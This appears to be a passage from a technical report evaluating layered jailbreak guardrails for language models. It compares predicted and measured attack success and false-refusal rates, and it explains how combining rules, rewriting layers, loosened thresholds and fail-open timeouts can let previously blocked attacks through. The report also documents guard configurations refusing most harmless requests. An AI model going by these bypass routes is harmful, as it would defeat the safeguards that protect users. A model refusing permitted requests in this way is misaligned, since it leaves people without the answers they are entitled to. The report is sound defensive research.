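| Layers together | Predicted attack success | Measured attack success | Best single layer |
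|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| All except the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and perturbation layer | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The prediction was too optimistic in every row except the first, where the guard model left almost nothing to measure. By McNemar's test, chance would not easily explain any of the five gaps. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone, so an operator paying to add the other layer would have got no measurable extra protection against this attack.

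Together, the six layers other than the guard model let 57.3% of attacks succeed, 7.4 points lower than the 64.7% for the perturbation layer, the best of the six on its own. The single-layer tests had predicted 47.3%, an improvement of 17.4 points, so combining the layers produced less than half of the expected gain.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between layers, but their figures suggest a simpler cause, luck in the searches. If two separate searches against the bare model each had a 74% success rate, with a correlation of 0.62 between them, both would succeed on only about 67% of requests, according to the formula above. The prediction method would therefore give 67% for a "pair" of layers that do not exist, while a real attack would succeed 74% of the time. This 7-point gap is about as large as the gaps of 7 to 9 points for the four real pairs.

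The problem grows with the number of layers. With six, one unlucky search can remove a request from the prediction, even if the attacker would usually succeed with it. The measured results for the assembled filter remain valid, as does the warning against predicting them from separate attacks. But the gaps between the predicted and measured results are weak evidence that the layers interfered with one another.

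Llama-2 let through 14.7% of attacks without protection and 5.3% with the priming prompt alone. The predicted rate for the six layers without the guard model was 1.3%, but the measured rate was 6.3%, so the five additional layers brought no improvement here either.

A tester can log every layer's verdicts on a fixed corpus and calculate the combined result from that log. Luck in the searches doesn't distort this result, but the result can't show what an attacker would find by searching against the complete filter.

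### Harmless requests that got no answer

False refusals are where the assembled filter differed most clearly from its parts. Alotaibi and Ahmed used JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests and 400 from OR-Bench. On Vicuna, the shares that got no answer were:

| Set-up | JailbreakBench | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No layers | 8% | 16% |
| Likelihood filter | 8% | 16% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 8% | 16% |
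| Early-layer probe | 15% | 17% |
| Perturbation layer | 20% | 31% |
| Middle-layer probe | 26% | 25% |
| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 39% | 86% |
| Refused with at least one single layer | 60% | 90% |
| All seven together | 83% | 99.5% |

The two surface layers refused none of these requests themselves, and their 8% and 16% are the model's own refusals. The priming prompt blocks nothing itself and works only by making the model refuse, but it left more harmless requests unanswered than any other layer did, including most of those in OR-Bench.

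The layers' false refusals overlapped somewhat. If they had been independent, at least one layer would have refused about 81% of the JailbreakBench requests instead of 60%. This overlap is good for users because fewer harmless requests are refused in total. A layer that responds to different features than the others may stop different attacks, but it may also refuse harmless requests that the others would have answered.

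Running the layers together removed the advantage because of the 23 extra refusals. The researchers attribute these to combining the priming prompt with the perturbation layer. On OR-Bench, only 2 of the 400 requests got an answer.

The full filter stopped only slightly more of the genetic search's attacks than the guard model alone, but it left far more requests unanswered. The guard model alone had an attack success rate of 3% and left 26% of the JailbreakBench requests unanswered. Adding the six other layers changed those figures to 2% and 83%. Without the guard model, the six layers left 82% unanswered and 57% of attacks succeeded, so almost all of the protection came from the guard model and most of the refusals came from the other layers.

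That doesn't prove the guard model should always run alone. The assembled-filter results come from the genetic search, and the priming prompt did much better than the guard model against rewriting. An operator worried about rewritten requests would have to test the two together against that attack, then decide whether the added protection is worth the extra refusals.

Such a comparison was not possible with Llama-2. It refused half of the JailbreakBench requests and 88% of the OR-Bench requests without any added layers. With all seven layers, it answered none of the 500.

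### How far the results carry

The Vicuna and Llama-2 models tested both date from 2023 and have 7 billion parameters. Modern models refuse different things, so these success rates are not a guide to how well a filter would protect one. The block rates of layers that read only the prompt should depend less on the model, since they were identical for both models. They still depend on the attack, as the guard model's results show.

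All the attacks were single-turn jailbreaks, and Alotaibi and Ahmed make no claim about prompt injections or multi-turn attacks.

These results also depend on the thresholds. At the researchers' 1% setting, the token-anomaly filter blocked none of the fluent, suffix or plain prompts on Vicuna. A looser setting might have caught some of them, with more false refusals. At the same 1% setting, the middle-layer probe blocked 26% of the harmless JailbreakBench requests, which shows how poorly a threshold can carry over to other prompts.

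The guard model returns a label and has no such threshold in this study. It wrongly refused more of these requests than either surface layer did, so the layers were not compared at the same false-refusal rate. A fairer test would adjust the surface layers' thresholds until they refused as many harmless requests as the guard model, and then compare attack success rates. This probably wouldn't make the likelihood filter effective against fluent attacks, because their wording is predictable, but it could change the result for the token-anomaly filter.

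Wang and colleagues' survey covers a wider range of attacks, with 1,000 human-written jailbreaks gathered online, 315 prompts in several languages, and 600 multi-turn attacks. It also uses attacks based on JailbreakBench requests, including machine-made suffixes, a genetic search, prompts from an attacking language model, and a method that splits a request into less suspicious parts. For harmless traffic, it uses 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 OR-Bench prompts. This breadth would help show whether the guard model's reversal is an exception.

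In their survey, Wang and colleagues rate classifiers more favourably than rules. They argue that classifiers capture more complex patterns and so generalise better to new jailbreaks, but need training data and computation. The results for Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model fit this argument when attacks left the request intact, but most of its measured advantage over the bare model disappeared when the attacker rewrote the request.

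Unlike the layered-safeguards study, the survey also measures how long each guardrail delays the response and how much graphics memory it needs. Output checks have to wait for the model to finish, and a perturbation layer needs several answers to each prompt. Two configurations with the same rates of attack success and false refusal can therefore differ greatly in delay and memory use.

### A light filter with a language model behind it

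Other tests broadly support the finding that a surface layer adds little to a strong set of checks. Luo and Han's perplexity filter, for instance, made much less difference behind three other input layers than it did alone. Operators more often ask what a semantic check adds to a light filter already in place.

Wizwand's *Safety Guardrail Classification on 630-scenario real-world benchmark (independent set)*, a public leaderboard, has figures for a fast filter called AgentTrust, the same filter with a language model as judge, and a language model working alone:

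| System | Unsafe cases missed | Safe cases flagged | Verdict accuracy | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrust | 6.4% | 2.1% | 95.4% | 2 ms |
| AgentTrust with a language-model judge | 0.3% | 4.8% | 90.5% | 9 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 1.7% | 3.2% | 85.1% | 1,271 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails using DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 98.4% | 55.1% | 4,315 ms |

Adding the judge cut misses from 6.4% to 0.3% but more than doubled false alarms. The combination also missed fewer unsafe cases than DeepSeek-V3 alone. The combination's median delay stayed very short, probably because the system sends only a minority of cases to the judge. If so, the average delay could be much longer than the median.

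Accuracy, however, falls by almost five points when the judge is added. It can't measure only whether the system separated safe cases from unsafe ones, because missing 0.3% of unsafe cases and flagging 4.8% of safe ones would give an accuracy of at least 95.2%. The benchmark presumably also allows other verdicts, such as a warning or a request for review, and the judge chose the wrong verdict more often. Misses and false alarms are more useful measures for an operator who cares about attacks getting through.

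These are leaderboard classification figures, which are weaker evidence than a documented paired comparison and don't include a protected model's responses. They also don't show whether adding the judge let through any unsafe case that AgentTrust caught on its own.

In the last row, NeMo Guardrails flagged nearly every safe case, although DeepSeek-V3, the model it used, flagged only 3.2% of them on its own. The instructions or settings around the model are therefore a likelier cause than the model itself. A different configuration of the same toolkit might have done far better, so comparisons between products can depend on who chose the configurations and how much effort they put into them.

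The same caution applies to tests that vendors publish. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026), published on Red Hat's developer site on October 2, 2026, compares Jev with Red Hat's own guardrails on safety performance, cost and delay. Red Hat develops NeMo Guardrails with NVIDIA and offers it through its OpenShift AI platform, so it has a commercial interest in the result. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, but readers should check whether both sides received the same inputs and equally careful tuning, and whether the thresholds were fixed before the test.

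Jev's maker, the American company TypeSafe AI, has an interest too. According to Journal du Net's *Jev*, the company released the model on September 15, 2026, and claims that it costs up to 444 times less than a general language model and runs up to 193 times faster. Jev takes a document and a closed question and returns a probability, a choice from a list, or a score. It can't write text. As a guardrail layer, it is a semantic check, and the operator has to choose the probability at which it blocks.

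Comparing Jev with an existing guardrail shows which one to choose if the operator can run only one. An operator who already has a pattern filter also needs results for Jev and the filter together, on the same attacks and harmless requests. If semantic checks really come to need that little computation, saving it will be a weaker reason to keep the pattern filter, and the filter's value will depend more on whether it stops anything the semantic check misses.

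## How an added layer can let a blocked attack through

Adding a semantic check such as Jev to a pattern filter can let through attacks that the filter used to block. A short proof shows that everything the filter blocked before will still be blocked, but the proof depends on several premises, and ordinary guardrails often violate one of them.

### What counts as a regression

A regression is an attack that the old configuration stops and the changed configuration lets through, with the same input, the same protected model and the same harmful result in view. Let S(x) be 1 if attack x obtains its harmful result and 0 if it doesn't. Then x is a regression if

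S_old(x) = 0 and S_new(x) = 1

An attack that succeeds against both configurations, like 29 of the 200 in the earlier example, is a shared weakness, not a regression. A new attack written against the new configuration is a regression only if the tester sends exactly the same text to the old configuration and the old one stops it. Even a long list of regressions found this way wouldn't show that the new configuration is weaker overall, because a search against the old one might find just as many inputs that only the new one stops.

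A regression is also different from a lost block. Suppose a pattern filter used to block a request for the system prompt, but under the new configuration the request reaches the model, which refuses it. This isn't a regression because the attack still fails, though now only the model's refusal stops it. A regression can also happen without a lost block. If no layer ever blocked an attack but the model always refused it, a new layer that alters the prompt may cause the model to comply.

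### Why an extra veto can't undo a block

Let B(x) be 1 if a configuration blocks attack x and 0 if it doesn't, and let b(x) be the new layer's own verdict in the same form. If any one block is final, then

B_new(x) = max(B_old(x), b(x)) ≥ B_old(x)

So the new configuration blocks everything the old one blocked. This holds under five premises:

- Every layer can only veto. It can block a text but can't cancel another layer's block.
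- The old layers receive the same text as before.
- The old layers keep their settings, including thresholds and versions.
- Every old layer still runs, unless another layer has already blocked the attack.
- A layer that receives the same text twice gives the same verdict twice.

To extend the proof to attack success, the model must also give the same response as before to every input that reaches it. Let h(x) be 1 if that response contains the harmful result. Then

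S_new(x) = (1 − B_new(x)) × h(x) ≤ (1 − B_old(x)) × h(x) = S_old(x)

Layers that check responses depend on this premise as well, because the model's response is the text they receive.

If all six premises hold, an added layer can't cause a regression, so every real regression means that at least one premise is false. A recorded regression may also be a grader's mistake. The proof doesn't show which premise is false, and a premise can be false without doing any harm. For example, a new layer that decodes encoded messages changes what the later layers receive, but it may help them catch more attacks.

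### An "allow" that outranks a block

Suppose a pattern filter blocks a message because it contains a stock phrase telling the model to drop its instructions. The operator then adds a semantic layer, which misclassifies the message as harmless fiction and returns "allow". If the guardrail treats that "allow" as final, the attack gets through even though the pattern filter still detects it.

Whether this can happen depends on the combining rule. Designers of access-control systems, which decide who may open or change which data, have dealt with the same problem for decades. OASIS, an industry standards body, defines several combining rules in XACML 3.0, a language for writing access policies. Each policy returns one of four results: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (the policy doesn't cover this request) or Indeterminate (the evaluation failed). The draft successor, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization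 Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), sets out the main rules step by step. With a Deny standing for a layer's block, they compare as follows:

| Combining rule | How it decides | Can a new Permit undo an old Deny? |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Any Deny wins | No |
| Permit-overrides | Any Permit wins | Yes |
| First-applicable | The first policy in the list that applies decides | Only if the new policy comes before the old one |
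| Permit-unless-deny | Any Deny wins, and anything else counts as Permit | No |
| Deny-unless-permit | Any Permit wins, and anything else counts as Deny | Yes |

Only deny-overrides and permit-unless-deny guarantee that a Deny from any layer blocks the request. Deny-unless-permit is strict with a single layer because it refuses anything that layer doesn't expressly allow, but with two layers, a Permit from either one lets an attack through even if the other denies it. Under first-applicable, adding the semantic layer at the end of the list keeps all the old blocks, but if it is added at the top, its Permit can let an attack through before the pattern filter runs.

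OASIS also lets users define their own combining rules, and guardrail builders do something similar. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's filter, any single block is final, but they cite published guardrails that combine classifiers through boosting (a weighted vote), a mixture of experts (which relies on different classifiers for different inputs) or logical reasoning over the verdicts. All three methods can allow an input that one classifier would block.

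An operator can also stop a layer from blocking attacks by changing its settings. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the documentation of its Azure OpenAI service as of October 2024, describes optional attack detectors with two modes. In filter mode, a detector blocks what it flags, while in annotate mode it only reports it. If an operator switches an old detector to annotate mode so that a new layer can make the final decision, the old detector may still report every attack it used to block, but it will no longer block them.

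### Averaged scores

Some guardrails combine scores instead of verdicts. Suppose a surface layer gives an attack a score of 0.9 and blocks anything that reaches 0.6. The operator adds a semantic layer, which gives the same attack 0.2, and the guardrail averages the two:

(0.9 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.55

The average is below 0.6, so the attack gets through. Any semantic score under 0.3 would have undone this block.

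Averaging has advantages too. An attack with a surface score of 0.5 and a semantic score of 0.8 averages 0.65, so the new configuration blocks an attack that the surface layer alone would have missed. A harmless message with scores of 0.7 and 0.1 averages 0.4 and now gets an answer. Taking the higher score instead would block both attacks but still refuse the harmless message. Averaging therefore loses some old blocks but reduces false refusals, and an operator who sees the second score only as extra protection may not notice this tradeoff.

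A majority vote carries the same risk. When a rule requires more than half of the layers to block an attack, two out of three are enough. If the operator adds a fourth layer that lets the attack pass, the vote is tied and the attack gets through.

### A different text for the old layers

Even if a new layer can't override the older layers' blocks, it can stop them from detecting an attack. Suppose a pattern filter blocks messages that ask the assistant to send money to an unrecognised account number. If the operator adds a privacy layer that replaces account numbers with a placeholder before the filter runs, the pattern no longer matches and the filter lets the request through.

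An added layer can also let a blocked attack through by removing only part of it. Suppose the CV from the earlier example contains three hidden instructions, one blatant and two subtle, and the old document check rejects the whole file because of the blatant one. A new layer ahead of that check deletes only the sentences it recognises as instructions. If it recognises only the blatant one, the document check may accept the file, and the model then reads the two subtle ones.

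Some layers also depend on markers around the text. Microsoft's filter checks a document for hidden instructions only if the developer has marked where the document begins and ends in the prompt. A new layer that removes those markers while cleaning up the prompt could disable the check, even though the filter's settings stay the same.

These failures tend to let attacks through because a pattern filter usually allows any message that matches none of its patterns. OASIS warns against this default in its security notes for XACML. Web servers accept several spellings of the same address, so a policy that covers only one of them can grant access by accident. According to the notes, the default is safe only in a closed environment, where every application is guaranteed to use the exact syntax the policies are written for. A chatbot's users can write whatever they like, and a layer that rewrites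 their messages adds more variants that the filter's author never considered.

Extra information can also make a guardrail's verdict worse. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tests guardrails for AI systems that plan physical tasks and reports that two of the guardrails let more attacks through when they received images along with the text.

Access-control systems that follow the OASIS XACML standard avoid this problem because the standard requires them to behave as if all the values they test were in place before the first test and could not change during the evaluation. A guardrail does not guarantee this if its layers can rewrite the prompt.

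### Thresholds loosened to make room

Adding a layer usually adds false refusals, and operators often limit how many they will accept. Suppose a surface layer blocks 1% of harmless messages and a new semantic layer also blocks 1%, so together they block up to 2%. To get back to 1%, the operator raises the surface layer's blocking threshold from 0.60 to 0.75. An attack that the surface layer scores at 0.70 now passes it. If the semantic layer also misses the attack, the result is a regression, caused by the higher threshold rather than by the new layer itself.

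If an operator limits the total share of ordinary instructions that a filter may block, each added layer reduces the share left for the others. Four of the layers in Alotaibi and Ahmed's filter had adjustable thresholds, each set to block 1% of the same ordinary instructions, so together they could block about 4%. To hold the total to 1%, an operator would have to set each to about 0.25%. The researchers did not make this adjustment, so their results wouldn't show any attacks it would let through.

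Coarse settings make the losses larger. Microsoft's filter rated harmful content as low, medium or high in severity, and customers chose which levels to block. If an operator adds a jailbreak detector but also changes the violence filter from blocking medium and high severity to blocking only high, plain requests for medium-severity violent content will get past that filter. The detector isn't designed to flag them because they contain no jailbreak.

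Comparing two configurations at equal false-refusal rates is still a fair way to choose between them, but it involves changing the old layers' settings. The tester should therefore expect some regressions even if every layer works as intended.

### Layers that don't run

Stopping after the first block saves time and does no harm when any block is final, but stopping after the first "allow" can let through an attack that a later layer would have blocked. Suppose a strong classifier checks every message, and the operator puts a quick semantic check in front of it to save computation, much as in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The classifier would then check only the messages that the quick check flags. Most messages would skip it, including attacks that look innocent to the quick check but that the classifier used to block.

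A slow layer can cause the same loss by using up the time available for checks. Suppose a guardrail has two seconds for all its checks and the old classifier needs 1.5 of them. If a new layer runs first and takes one second, the classifier can't finish, and the outcome depends on how the system handles a missing verdict. With Microsoft's filter, as of October 2024, a request went ahead unfiltered if the filter was down or couldn't finish in time. The reply carried the normal success code, and only an error message in the filter's part of the record showed that the check hadn't happened. A tester who saved only the reply would conclude that the filter had examined the attack and allowed it.

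A system "fails open" if it allows a request when a check returns no decision, and "fails closed" if it refuses the request. In OASIS's terms, the part of the system that carries out decisions can be permit-biased, granting everything without an explicit Deny, or deny-biased, refusing everything without an explicit Permit. Deny-biased enforcement prevents a timeout from letting a request through, but nobody gets an answer during an outage.

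Even with deny-biased enforcement, the combining rule can let a blocked attack through. Suppose the old layer crashes on an attack it would have blocked, and the new layer permits the attack. Permit-unless-deny and deny-overrides both make every Deny a veto, but they handle the crash differently. Permit-unless-deny treats it as no objection and returns Permit, so the attack goes through. Under deny-overrides, OASIS's procedure returns Indeterminate because the failed policy might have denied the request, and deny-biased enforcement then refuses it. Under first-applicable, a crash at the top of the list ends the evaluation, so if a new layer there fails, the old layers never run.

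### Verdicts that change by chance

The language model in Arize's input filter didn't always give the same message the same verdict. If a layer has a 40% chance of blocking an attack, two runs of an unchanged configuration will show a block followed by a miss 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. If the protected model then answers the attack, the result looks exactly like a regression.

The veto argument still works for probabilities. The chance that at least one of two layers blocks an attack can't be lower than the chance that the first one does. If the old layer blocks it with probability *p*, the new one with probability *q*, and the two verdicts are independent, the combined probability is

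1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

With *p* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.5, this is 0.7. So if, over many runs, the old configuration blocks an attack 40% of the time and the new one only 20%, random variation in the verdicts can't fully explain the drop, and one of the other premises must be false.

Access-control rules don't usually have this problem. OASIS requires that any function users add to ACAL return a result that depends only on its inputs. A language model on a shared server may not meet that requirement, because its output can vary with the other requests in the batch.

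### A model that answers differently

The remaining premise, that the model's own response stays the same, can fail when a layer changes the prompt. The model may then answer a request it previously refused, even if every other layer gives the same verdict as before.

The perturbation layer in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study works only if its small changes break the attack, so that the model refuses most of the four altered copies. But the model's refusal may also depend on the exact wording. If it refuses the original prompt but complies with three of the four copies, the layer returns one of the three harmful answers. The researchers describe this as a possible mechanism, and their results for Llama-2 are consistent with it. *Breaking the Assumptions* reports that attacks on one model, Phi-4, succeeded more often with the same kind of layer.

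*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) explains that removing random capitals and stray symbols from a prompt can also help an attacker, because the added layer may give the model a clearer version of the harmful request.

A changed response may also get past an output layer that would have caught the old one. For example, Microsoft trained and tested its filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on eight languages and warned that their quality might vary in others. If a new layer adds an instruction to answer in the user's own language, a harmful answer that the output filter would have blocked in English might pass in a language outside those eight.

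### When an override is intended

Operators sometimes add a semantic layer so that it can overrule a crude pattern. Red Hat's pattern filter blocked harmless questions about a laptop and a webcam, and a keyword filter in Arize's shop would block a customer's request to ignore a duplicate charge. Arize therefore sends ambiguous messages to a language model, arguing that a pattern "should not be the final word on intent".

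The proof itself supports this objection to making every layer a veto, because the inequality B_new(x) ≥ B_old(x) holds for harmless messages as well as attacks. If all the premises hold, no added layer can restore an answer that the old configuration wrongly refused. To reduce a pattern filter's false refusals, an operator has to rewrite the pattern, change the text the filter receives, or allow something to overrule the filter.

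But protection can fall sharply. Suppose a surface layer misses 40% of attacks and a semantic layer misses 30%, independently of each other. If either layer could block a message, only 12% of attacks would get past both. Now suppose the guardrail consults the semantic layer only about messages the surface layer has flagged, and treats its "allow" as final. An attack gets through if the surface layer misses it (40%), or if the surface layer flags it and the semantic layer releases it (0.6 × 0.3 = 18%). In total, 58% of attacks get through, compared with 40% for the surface layer alone. However good the semantic layer is, it can't add protection in this arrangement, because it can only release messages. Attackers can also word their messages to get the semantic layer to release them.

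Arize's filter limits this risk by blocking any message that matches a strong pattern and sending only ambiguous matches to the language model. Whether it still lets through attacks that were previously blocked depends on the configuration it replaces. If the old filter blocked all ambiguous messages, such regressions are likely, because the language model can only release some of them. If the old filter let them all through, there are no regressions, because the language model can only block more.

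Even when an override is intended, the operator should write down which patterns the semantic layer may overrule, what score or verdict it needs to do so, and what happens if it crashes or times out. The corpus then needs both attacks and harmless messages that trigger exactly those patterns, and the tester should send each one several times because the verdict may vary.

Suppose the overridable patterns flag 900 harmless messages and 100 attacks, and the semantic layer releases 855 of the harmless messages and 8 of the attacks. The operator can then weigh the 855 harmless messages that now get through against the 8 attacks that are no longer blocked, after adjusting for how common attacks are in real traffic and checking how many of the 8 the model refuses. If the semantic layer also releases a message that matched a pattern it had no authority to overrule, that release violates the written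 rule and isn't part of this tradeoff.

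## Published cases of lost protection, real and apparent

Several published tests report that protection got worse in some respect after a guardrail layer was added or replaced. Many of these losses are doubtful, either because the two configurations differed in more than that layer or because the counts were small.

### Six defences on six open models

*Breaking the Assumptions*, published in August 2026, has the most cases. Its three researchers collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and sent them to six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The prompts are fluent text, such as role-play and invented scenarios. Each model received them without a defence and then behind each of five defences:

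- SmoothLLM makes ten copies of the prompt, changes about a tenth of the characters in each at random, has the model answer all ten, and follows the majority.
- Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of the text, has the model fill in the gaps, and takes a majority vote over seven such versions.
- Semantic smoothing takes a majority vote over seven rewrites, such as paraphrases, summaries and translations.
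- Erase-and-Check deletes text from the end of the prompt and blocks the prompt if a safety filter flags any of the shortened versions.
- The perplexity filter blocks prompts with improbable wording.

The attack success rates, in percent, were:

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Self-denoised | Semantic smoothing | Erase-and-Check | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 36 | 32 | 20 | 11 |
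| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 28 | 62.5 | 43 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.5 | 11 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Attacks succeeded more often with a defence than without one in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence. Seven of those 11 involved models that had refused all 100 prompts without a defence. Their attack success rate was already zero and couldn't fall, so any change caused by random variation or a grading error would look like lost protection. The rates for Phi-4 and Granite could move either way, and of their ten results, four rose and six fell.

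The largest rise was Phi-4's under SmoothLLM, from 24 successful prompts to 38. SmoothLLM's developers built it for attacks that end in a machine-made string, which often stops working when a few characters change. If the random changes break the attack in each copy with probability α, the chance that they break it in at least half of *N* copies is

Σ C(*N*, *t*) αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from *t* = *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*

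With ten copies, this is 95% when α = 0.7 and 0.2% when α = 0.1. A few typing errors don't change what a role-play prompt means, so α should be close to zero and SmoothLLM should make almost no difference. The formula gives no reason to expect a rise.

The researchers hypothesize that the noise leaves the request readable but disturbs the wording that the model's refusals depend on. A model that refuses firmly still refuses, while one near the borderline, like Phi-4, may start to comply. They predict that more noise would widen the gap for such models, but they tested only one noise level.

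The vote could also raise the attack success rate even without the noise. The undefended model answered each prompt once, while SmoothLLM collected ten answers. An attack that succeeds in 70% of single attempts will succeed in at least six out of ten about 85% of the time, and one that succeeds in 30% will do so about 5% of the time. Voting therefore raises the overall rate if enough prompts are like the first. Running the same vote on ten unaltered copies of each prompt would show how much of the rise comes from the noise.

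The statistical evidence for the rise is modest. The reported p-value is about 0.03, with no correction for the 30 combinations tested. The Bonferroni threshold for 30 tests is 0.0017, and even if only the ten results for Phi-4 and Granite are counted, it is 0.005.

Their test also treats the two sets of outcomes as unrelated samples, although both came from the same 100 prompts. A paired test could give a much stronger or a weaker result. If 14 prompts began succeeding and none stopped, McNemar's test would give p ≈ 0.0001. If the 38 successes included none of the original 24, it would give p ≈ 0.10. The researchers have released their records, so readers could count the matched outcomes and run the paired test.

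### Rises that the layer should be unable to cause

Five of the 11 rises occurred with Erase-and-Check or the perplexity filter, which can only block. By the veto argument, adding either one can't make an attack succeed unless something else also changed.

DeepSeek's rise from 0 to 11 successful attacks under Erase-and-Check is unlikely to be chance. No attacks succeeded without a defence, so all 11 changes went in the same direction, and McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.001. This remains significant after correcting for 30 tests, unlike Phi-4's reported rise under SmoothLLM. It is one of the strongest rises in the table, but Erase-and-Check shouldn't be able to cause one, so the two conditions probably differed in some other way, perhaps in settings, software or grading.

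Erase-and-Check may not have run as described, either. The researchers count 91 successful jailbreaks among records in which every shortened version was labeled unsafe. If those labels came from the safety filter, Erase-and-Check should have blocked all 91.

The perplexity filter is an even clearer check on the method. Its detector flagged none of 3,000 records, yet Gemma's rate rose from 0% to 5% and Phi-4's fell from 24% to 11%. The researchers also report that a separate rule based on token ratios "filtered" 803 records, but they don't make clear whether it blocked them. Blocking could explain Phi-4's fall but not Gemma's rise. If the rule blocked nothing, this condition was a rerun of the undefended model, and Phi-4's rate moved 13 points with no working filter, almost as much as the 14-point effect on Phi-4 attributed to SmoothLLM.

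One pattern supports the researchers' hypothesis. All three defences that alter the prompt raised Phi-4's rate to between 32% and 38%, compared with 11% to 24% in the three conditions that should leave the prompt unaltered, including the one with no defence. Granite doesn't show this pattern, since its lowest and highest rates both came from defences that alter the prompt. Altering prompts could plausibly weaken Phi-4's refusals, but the audit doesn't establish that it does.

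The audit's results also include an apparent rise of 28.8 points for a sixth defence, a monitor that reads the whole conversation after every turn. This figure comes from comparing multi-turn attacks on the monitored models with single-turn prompts on the undefended ones, and the researchers warn that the two aren't comparable. The monitor performed badly, raising an alarm in only 306 of 2,526 successful attacks, but missing an attack doesn't make a system weaker than it was without the monitor.

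### A tripled success rate on Llama-2

The perturbation layer in Alotaibi and Ahmed's filter works like SmoothLLM, with four copies instead of ten. On Llama-2, their genetic search succeeded in 15% of attempts without any layer and in 50% with this one. The two searches produced different prompts, however, so the researchers also tested both sets of 100 prompts from one run with and without the layer:

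| Prompts found by searching against | Success without the layer | Success with the layer | Succeeded only with the layer | Succeeded only without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bare model | 15% | 17% | 11 | 9 |
| The perturbation layer | 42% | 53% | 23 | 12 |

Most of the 38-point rise, from 15% to 53%, came from the prompts. The search against the layer favoured prompts that still worked after random changes, and these were also much stronger against the bare model. If the prompts are changed first and the layer is added second, the prompts account for 27 points and the layer for 11. In the opposite order, the prompts account for 36 points and the layer for 2.

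The remaining effect may be real. On the stronger prompts, 23 attacks succeeded only with the layer and 12 only without it (p = 0.09). If the true proportions are similar to these, a test would need about 220 prompts for an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05.

Llama-2 refused 70 of 100 prompts in the search without the layer but only 4 in the search with it. This is consistent with the idea that altered copies can get past a fragile refusal, although the difference in prompts may also explain it. The layer still blocked every attack that used the fixed machine-made suffix, the kind of attack it was designed for.

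Other layers had the same problem in the separate searches. The attack success rate on Llama-2 was 30% with the middle-layer probe, twice the undefended rate, and 18% with the likelihood filter. Both layers can only block. The extra search time the attacker gets against a layer matters more on a model like Llama-2, where the first search fell far short of the strongest prompts it could have found.

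### NVIDIA's 2023 scan, row by row

NVIDIA's old scan of its sample chatbot covered twelve attack classes in four configurations. Protection never fell in nine of them. The other three each had one fall:

| Attack class | Bare model | General instructions added | Conversation rules added | Input and output checks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "continuation" | 92.8% | 69.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| "lmrc" | 85.0% | 81.9% | 86.5% | 94.4% |
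| "dan" | 27.3% | 40.7% | 61.3% | 52.7% |

The "continuation" tests check whether the model completes a text with a slur. Protection on these tests fell by 23 points when NVIDIA added general instructions, which change what the model reads and can therefore change its answer. The actual loss may be larger, because the score averages two automatic detectors. In NVIDIA's detailed results for the configuration with instructions, the detector that looks for slurs passed only 39.1% of responses, but the other passed all of them, which raised the average to 69.5%.

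The "dan" prompts ask the model to play a character without restrictions. Protection against them fell from 61.3% to 52.7% when NVIDIA added the input and output checks. If these checks only block, they can't have caused the fall, and the sample is small enough for chance to be a reasonable explanation. NVIDIA's detailed results for the configuration before this step average 15 tests, apparently with five responses per test and two detectors per response, so 61.3% corresponds to 92 passes out of 150 verdicts. If the last configuration had the same number of tests, 52.7% corresponds to 79 passes. Even if all the verdicts were independent, the p-value for the difference would be about 0.13.

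The class averages also hide some losses. When NVIDIA added the conversation rules, the "dan" average rose by almost 21 points, but two of its 15 prompts got worse, one slightly and one sharply. For the prompt that got sharply worse, none of the five responses showed signs of the unrestricted character before the change, and all five did afterwards. If the rules had no effect, the five affected responses would all come from the new configuration only once in C(10, 5) = 252 times. The chance of seeing this in at least one of 15 prompts is about 6%. This result is a good candidate for a regression, but the other detector, which seems to look for refusals, failed all ten responses, so the old configuration may not have stopped the attack either.

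NVIDIA's summary table leaves out a thirteenth class, "glitch", whose score fell from 43.6% to 4.8% at the same step. This class uses rare strings that can make a model behave oddly, and its prompts probably ask the model to repeat them. If so, a chatbot that declines because the request is off topic would fail the test, and the lower score would reflect refusals instead of lost protection.

A draft of a newer scan, with Llama-3.3-70B as the protected model, appears to show much heavier losses, but NVIDIA may have swapped the first two columns, for the bare model and for general instructions. As labeled, the results show general instructions lowering protection in 12 of 16 classes, including a fall from 100% to 10% for one set of prompt injections. It would be surprising for a bare model to stop every one of those injections, and the scores listed for it closely resemble those of the configuration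 with both instructions and conversation rules. If the columns were swapped, the instructions improved protection in those 12 classes.

### Newer guard models that catch less

Replacing a layer with a newer version can also lose protection. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 guardrail products and guard models on more than 100,000 safe and unsafe examples based on over 150 safety policies. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are really unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe examples that the guard model flags):

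F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

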